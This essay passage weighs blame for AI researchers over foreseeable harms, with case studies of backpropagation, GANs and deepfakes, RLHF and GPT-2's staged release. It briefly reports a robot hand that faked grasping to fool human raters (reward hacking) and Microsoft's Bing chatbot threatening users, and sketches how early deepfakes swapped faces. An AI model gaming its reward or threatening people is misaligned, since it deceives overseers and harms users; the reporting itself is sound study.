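With these invented figures, a researcher who ignored a detailed warning took a much bigger risk than one who ignored a vague one. But even a 3% chance of serious harm doesn't excuse everyone, because under the Hand formula it can be a good reason to take a precaution that imposes little burden.

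The critic would also have to decide which warnings are similar enough to count. The share that came true will probably be low if he includes every newspaper scare, but it may be much higher if he includes only articles by leading mathematicians. He should report the share for several samples, because otherwise he can pick one that supports the verdict he wants.

Believing a prediction can affect whether it comes true. Bronfman describes passengers on a sinking ship who have good reason to think that the life raft will reach the shore. They all climb aboard, and their weight makes it less likely to get there. Similarly, a warning can fail to come true because people believed it. If an engineer warns that a dam is weak and the owners strengthen it, the fact that the dam holds doesn't show that the warning was a false alarm. It may be hard to tell whether the dam would have held without the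 repairs.

### Outcomes that are still unknown

The worst outcomes people fear from AI have not happened, but this is only weak evidence against the warnings. Suppose we think two views are equally likely to be right: that AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that it has no chance of causing one. Ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% likely on the first view and certain on the second, so they should lower our confidence in the first view only from 50% to about 47%.

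If a warning of human extinction ever comes true, nobody will be left to record it, so anyone who looks back at such warnings will find that none has come true, however good the reasons for them were. Critics have to judge these warnings by their arguments and by whether the smaller events they predicted have happened, such as AI agents escaping the limits their makers set.

If a disaster is one that people would survive, they may later find today's verdict on the early AI researchers too lenient or too harsh, depending on whether it happens. Suppose that nobody today can tell whether the evidence makes such a disaster 50% or 5% likely by 2050. If it happens, people in 2050 should estimate that today's evidence made it about 46% likely, and anyone who now excuses the researchers may seem blind. If it doesn't happen, they should estimate about 21% from the same evidence, and the researchers'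 harshest critics may seem hysterical. Researchers can make these later judgments fairer by writing down now how likely they think a disaster is, why, and what would change their minds.

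## What four AI research projects could have foreseen and done

Researchers seldom publish estimates of the harm their work might do, so critics have to use papers and interviews to infer what the researchers expected. Sometimes this is easy, as when OpenAI held back a language model for nine months in 2019 and explained which kinds of misuse it feared. But critics have almost no evidence of this kind for the 1986 paper on backpropagation.

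### Backpropagation, 1986

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described backpropagation in Nature in October 1986. Their paper is four pages long and doesn't mention risk. Its most ambitious example is a network that learned the relationships in two invented 12-person families, one English and one Italian. There were 104 facts to learn, such as who was whose aunt. The researchers trained the network on 100 of them and tested whether it could work out the other four. A reader in 1986 could have predicted that larger networks would learn more, but had little reason to expect that people might lose control of one.

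The paper is indirectly linked to later dangers. Backpropagation trains nearly all of today's neural networks, including those in the three later projects, but also those used in spam filters and medical scanners. Other people had also discovered it independently.

The authors could have added a paragraph about war and surveillance, which Weizenbaum was complaining about that same year, but it would have changed very little. They could also have withheld the method for a year or two. That would have delayed its benefits along with its harms, and nobody could have used the extra time to prepare, because nobody knew what to prepare for. Asking about the dangers again each time the networks improved would have taken little effort and been more useful. Hinton now wishes he had thought about safety sooner.

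### Generative adversarial networks, 2014

One night in 2014, some friends asked Ian Goodfellow, a doctoral student of Bengio's in Montreal, for help with a program that could create photographs. According to MIT Technology Review's *The GANfather* (2018), they were in a bar, and he went home, wrote the code that night and found that it worked the first time. He had invented the generative adversarial network, or GAN.

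A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates how likely each image is to be real. Let D(x) be its estimate for a real photograph x, and D(G(z)) its estimate for a fake that the generator made from random numbers z. The discriminator trains to increase

log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z)))

and the generator trains to reduce it. A good discriminator might give real photographs 0.9 and fakes 0.1, for a score of about −0.2. When it can only guess, it gives both 0.5 and the score falls to about −1.4. By then the fakes pass as real, which is all the generator has trained to achieve.

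Goodfellow and his co-authors knew that a GAN would make fakes. In their 2014 paper, they compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, but they wrote nothing about people who might use the fakes to deceive or humiliate anyone. Their sample images were small, often blurry pictures of things like handwritten digits and faces. Bengio, a co-author, later admitted that for most of his career he hadn't considered harmful uses of his research.

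Goodfellow talked about fakes before they became a scandal. In July 2017 he suggested that very plausible fake YouTube videos might be possible within three years, according to The Economist's *Fake news* (2017). On 7 November he told a conference that people might have to get used to not believing most of the video they see online. MIT Technology Review's *AI Could Set Us Back 100 Years* (2017) also quotes his defence that people were already using Photoshop: "We're speeding up things that are already possible."

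Five days before that conference, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" had opened a forum for videos in which he put celebrities' faces on the bodies of porn actors. The date comes from Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia. Vice's *The Toxic Online Culture of AI Assisted Porn* reports that users were soon sharing videos of their high-school girlfriends and other private citizens.

### Whether the first deepfakes used GANs

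Many people trace deepfakes back to Goodfellow. Notre Dame Magazine's *Facebook’s Mark Zuckerberg — or is it?* says some experts think his "beer-fueled breakthrough" threatens the future of democracy. But the first face-swapping program had no discriminator, so it wasn't a GAN. Mirsky and Lee (2020), in *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes*, explain how it worked:

1. An encoder network learns to compress photographs of two people, an actor and a celebrity, into short summaries.
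2. Two decoder networks learn to turn the summaries back into photographs. One sees only the actor's face and the other sees only the celebrity's.
3. Because both people share one encoder, the summaries come to record things that any face has, such as its expression and the direction it is looking.
4. To make a fake, the user gives the encoder a picture of the actor and sends the summary to the celebrity's decoder, which draws the celebrity's face with the actor's expression.

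This took between 2,000 and 5,000 pictures of each person. Other programmers later added adversarial training, as in a tool called FaceSwap-GAN, to make the faces more convincing.

GANs may still have influenced the first program indirectly. Its creator said his algorithm was similar to one from Nvidia, probably the one in *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks* (Liu, Breuel and Kautz, 2017). *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks*, published that March, did use GANs. But its method also relied on a shared summary of two kinds of image, which he could have borrowed without the GANs.

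The first deepfakes used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, so they are more closely related to Hinton's research than to Goodfellow's. In 2006 Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov published an influential paper on how to train deep autoencoders, and they tested their method partly on pictures of faces. Critics who blame Hinton for AI hardly ever mention face-swapping, but Goodfellow's name often comes up in discussions of it.

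GANs have a much more direct link to a later program, DeepNude, a June 2019 app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Synced (2019) reports that the app's core technique was pix2pix, a kind of GAN that Berkeley researchers had proposed in 2017 for turning one sort of image into another. *Face Deepfakes* (2025), a review of face-swapping methods, also lists GANs among the most popular techniques, along with autoencoders and the newer diffusion models.

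If Goodfellow had never published, the first deepfakes would probably have appeared at about the same time, though DeepNude might have come later. Not publishing would also have held back useful work. Physicists have used GANs to speed up simulations of particle collisions, and medical researchers hope to use them to produce artificial patient records that protect privacy.

An easier precaution in 2014 would have been to point out the danger and start work on detecting fakes. By early 2018, Goodfellow was leading a team on the security of machine learning at Google, and he warned that earlier technologists had treated security as an afterthought. Starting four years sooner might have helped a little. But Hany Farid, an expert on detecting fakes, told MIT Technology Review that people in his field were "fundamentally in a weak position", because GANs would adapt to whatever he found. A forger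 can use a published detector as the discriminator and train a generator to fool it.

Researchers who adapted GANs later had a better chance to prevent harm. In 2018 a Brazilian group used a variant called CycleGAN to censor nudity in photographs, according to Synced. CycleGAN trains one network to turn one kind of picture into another, and a second network to reverse the change. Training it to put clothes on people therefore also trains it to take them off, and anyone who understands the method can see this before running it. By then deepfakes had been in the news for months. Researchers in that position can foresee the exact harm and take the easy precaution of publishing the paper but keeping the second network private.

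### Learning from human preferences, 2017

In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to teach AI things that people can recognise but can't easily define. It is hard to write a formula that scores backflips, so the researchers showed a person pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. A second network, called a reward model, learned to predict the person's choices, and the robot trained to get high scores from it. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip. This method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

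Paul Christiano led this work, and his co-authors included Dario Amodei, who had helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and Legg, who had called AI his number 1 risk for the century. They did it because they were worried about AI, and they hoped to solve Wiener's problem of making sure that a machine's purpose is the one people really want. OpenAI also reported a way the method could fail. In one test, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

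The method proved commercially valuable. OpenAI applied it to language models, and in 2022 reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT, released that November, also used the method. Two months later, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and Microsoft and Google were soon racing to build rival products.

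Early in 2023 Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that it is hard to make progress on harder safety problems before anyone has tried the simple solutions, because many of those problems appear only in working systems. He thought RLHF mattered little to profits, since training a model to imitate good answers would have worked nearly as well. He also thought companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once they needed it. He made a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

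A critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, out of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. Christiano answered that an extra 2% to 5% might bring human-level AI forward by a week or two. The critic thought 8 to 16 weeks was closer, partly because the new money would go more directly into building such AI and partly because ChatGPT might have made the race between companies much worse.

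They also disagreed about why ChatGPT succeeded. Christiano attributed its success mostly to its chat format and to how easily anyone could try it. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users in February 2023. Some people believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, while others answered that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Nobody in the argument knew for sure how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, so it is poor evidence for either side.

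Another objection is that Christiano's work either made no difference, because other people would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right that a project can do some harm and still be worthwhile. But publishing in 2017 probably brought forward the commercial effects along with any safety benefits, so the early start was worthwhile only if safety researchers used the time well.

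They used it less well than Christiano had hoped. He wanted to move on quickly to more advanced methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He later admitted that he had expected these to start working with models about a hundred times smaller than they needed. He said the most compelling argument against his work was that he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked with small models. That would have meant less experience with how RLHF fails.

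The critic remembered Christiano saying, before ChatGPT, that RLHF was unlikely to have such a large effect, though he added that he might be misremembering. If his memory is right, Christiano had discussed this exact risk in advance and judged it small.

### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text fairly convincingly. It had 1.5 billion parameters and had trained on 8 million web pages. OpenAI published a paper about it but released only a version about a twelfth the size, because it feared people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, fill social media with abuse, and produce spam and phishing messages. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

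OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's news stories were, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a version half the size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. The fear of misuse was therefore reasonable, although hardly anyone seems to have used the model that way.

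The delay probably didn't prevent the misuse. In August 2019 two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full model, which had taken about $50,000 of computing to train. Spammers could have used that copy, or OpenAI's original from November onwards. GPT-2 probably wasn't good enough to be worth their trouble, since its longer texts tended to wander off the subject.

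OpenAI's predictions look better over a longer period. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only as an online service, so that it could watch for misuse and cut people off. In 2022 it said it had expected disinformation but had also stopped misuse it hadn't foreseen or hadn't expected to be so common, such as spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. In 2024 it reported that groups in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its models in covert campaigns to influence public opinion, a kind of harm it had predicted five years too early.

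People still disagree about whether OpenAI was right to delay GPT-2. Critics said at the time that OpenAI was seeking publicity and that other researchers couldn't check its results. The episode is now often told as a joke, because GPT-2 is a free download that runs on a laptop and is far weaker than any current chatbot. This is hindsight bias in the opposite direction from usual, since a precaution against a danger that never arrives looks silly afterwards even if it was sensible at the time. OpenAI could end the delay whenever it liked, but it couldn't take the model back once strangers had downloaded it.

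The delay also influenced Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who tried to copy GPT-2 and planned to release the result in the summer of 2019. After talking to OpenAI and others, he decided not to release it, because he wanted to encourage a habit of caution for more dangerous models. This is the kind of spiral Glover hoped for when he argued that one scientist's refusal can make another's more likely.

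### How the verdicts differ

The table applies four of the standards for blame to each project.

| Project | What its authors foresaw | What they should have foreseen | Warnings they ignored | If outcomes count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | No blame | No blame for loss of control | Weak case | Too little fault for the outcome to increase |
| GANs | No blame in 2014 | Slight, for not mentioning fakes | Slight | More, because of DeepNude |
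| Human preferences | Possible, if the risk was unjustified | Disputed | No blame | Depends on how much it sped up AI |
| GPT-2 | No blame | No blame | No blame | No blame so far |

Judgments under the four standards differ most for learning from human preferences. The researchers knew the warnings and were trying to address them, so critics can accuse them of recklessness but not ignorance. Christiano had respectable reasons for taking the risk, though he relied on an optimistic guess about how soon his other methods would work.

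Blame for GANs depends on whether a reasonable researcher in 2014 would have considered that people might misuse fake images. This was easy to foresee, since the method was designed to make realistic fakes. But a warning in the paper would probably have prevented very little misuse, so the fault is small.

If outcomes increase blame, we have to get the history right before assigning it. If the first deepfakes make Goodfellow more blameworthy, we should blame him less once we learn that they didn't use his invention, and blame the people who developed autoencoders more. It seems odd that a person's guilt could depend on which design an anonymous programmer happened to choose.

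GPT-2 shows a different problem with judging by outcomes. If OpenAI had released the full model in February 2019 without considering the risks, the result would probably have been similar. Judged by outcome, a careful laboratory and a careless one would then look equally good. People can credit OpenAI for its caution only if they judge its decision by what it could have known at the time.

### Broad and narrow descriptions of a harm

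These verdicts also change with how we describe the harm. "Misuse" was foreseeable for every one of these projects, as it is for email and kitchen knives. "Fake sexual images of real people" is much more specific, and whether Goodfellow could have foreseen it depends on the date and on how much detail we ask for:

- In 2014 anyone could foresee that someone would misuse a GAN somehow.
- In 2014 Goodfellow and his co-authors could foresee convincing fake pictures, because they were trying to make them. They had less reason to expect fakes of a chosen person, since the original GAN gave its users no control over whose face appeared.
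- In 2017 Goodfellow did foresee fake videos of real people, and he expected them fairly soon.
- The articles on his 2017 predictions mention news and politicians but not sex. He may have thought of it without saying so, or the journalists may have left it out.

He was right about the technology but apparently missed its main use. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic. By contrast, one of the best-known early political deepfakes was a video of Barack Obama that BuzzFeed made in 2018 to warn people about deepfakes.

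Goodfellow should have foreseen misuse of some kind, but so should almost every inventor. He has a fair defence for not foreseeing fake sexual images in 2014, but a weaker one for 2017. People had used Photoshop for years to put celebrities' faces on naked bodies, and since Goodfellow cited Photoshop in his own defence, he might have considered how people used it.

Under the rule from the *Wagon Mound* case, the harm has to be of a foreseeable kind, but lawyers could argue about whether a fake video of a politician and a fake sexual video of a classmate do the same kind of harm. Both use a real person's likeness without permission. But the political video mainly harms the people it deceives, while the sexual video humiliates the person it shows even if nobody believes it.

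A sensible way to choose a description of the harm is to ask which precautions it would have suggested to a researcher. "Misuse" is too broad to suggest any in particular. Someone who expects fake news might teach people to be sceptical, as Goodfellow proposed, or help news organisations sign their videos. Neither does much for a woman whose former boyfriend has made a fake sexual video of her. A researcher who had foreseen such videos might have kept sexual images out of training data, or pressed websites to remove the videos quickly. Nobody needed to predict which app would make them or who the victims would be, because the precautions would have been the same.

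The same test works for the other projects. OpenAI's list for GPT-2 was specific enough to be useful, since a company that expects phishing can look for it. For RLHF, the prediction that it might speed up AI is too vague to act on. A more specific prediction, that it would make chatbots popular enough to start a race between companies, might have led the researchers to think harder about when to publish or which companies should have it. For backpropagation, the only consequences that were both foreseeable in 1986 and specific enough to act on were the military uses that Weizenbaum had already described.

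### Whether researchers now anticipate harm better

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required authors to include a statement about the broader impact of their work, both harmful and beneficial. Nobody had asked this of Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, or of Goodfellow, who presented GANs at the same conference in 2014. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected all the 2020 statements and found that authors tended to write more about benefits than harms. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample and found that the statements varied a good deal in specificity, from naming a particular harm and who might suffer it to generalities that would fit almost any paper.

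In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that includes a question about whether authors discussed possible negative effects. A checklist takes less time and is harder to forget, but a busy author can answer it without much thought.

Even in research on attacks against AI, where harm is the subject, many papers don't discuss ethics. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, examined 80 papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of language technology. They found no discussion of ethics in 41 of them. Only 37% mentioned that criminals might misuse the research, and none reported having warned the makers of a vulnerable system before publishing. Many of the papers attacked old models or small ones that the researchers had trained themselves, so the lack of reported warnings is less serious than it sounds.

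The papers also contradicted each other about what could go wrong. Some researchers who proposed defences said nobody could misuse them, while another team pointed out that criminals could study its defence to find a way round it. A few were more careful, including a team that studied how to extract private data from a model and planted invented data in it first, to avoid exposing any real person's secrets.

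Some authors may have thought about misuse without mentioning it. But in a field where researchers publish working methods of attack, adding a few sentences on who might misuse them and how to prevent that takes very little effort.

Standard questions are often too broad to help. One checklist for language researchers includes the question of whether anyone could use their work to harm or oppress people, or to spread disinformation. Lent and colleagues point out that for security research the answer is usually yes. The question therefore does little to help security researchers identify which papers need extra care.

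Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, offer a more specific method. They studied 774 uses of AI, 261 of them harmful, and drew up charts to help a team judge, before building anything, whether AI can do a task well enough to be safe. For example, a rough transcript of a voicemail is still useful, but one of a trial could be disastrous. The method might catch many ordinary failures, but it works only for people who already have a particular product in mind, which the inventors of backpropagation and GANs did not. The study also left out deliberate misuse such as deepfake pornography, so the method wouldn't have helped anyone foresee DeepNude.

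Researchers today write about harm more often than they did in 1986 or 2014. That doesn't show that they predict it better, because these studies record whether authors mentioned a danger, not whether they were right. The 2020 statements would allow a proper test. They are public, their authors wrote them before knowing what would happen, and some of the research has been in use for years. Someone could take a random sample, list the specific harms each author predicted, and count how many of them have occurred and how many serious harms have occurred that nobody mentioned.
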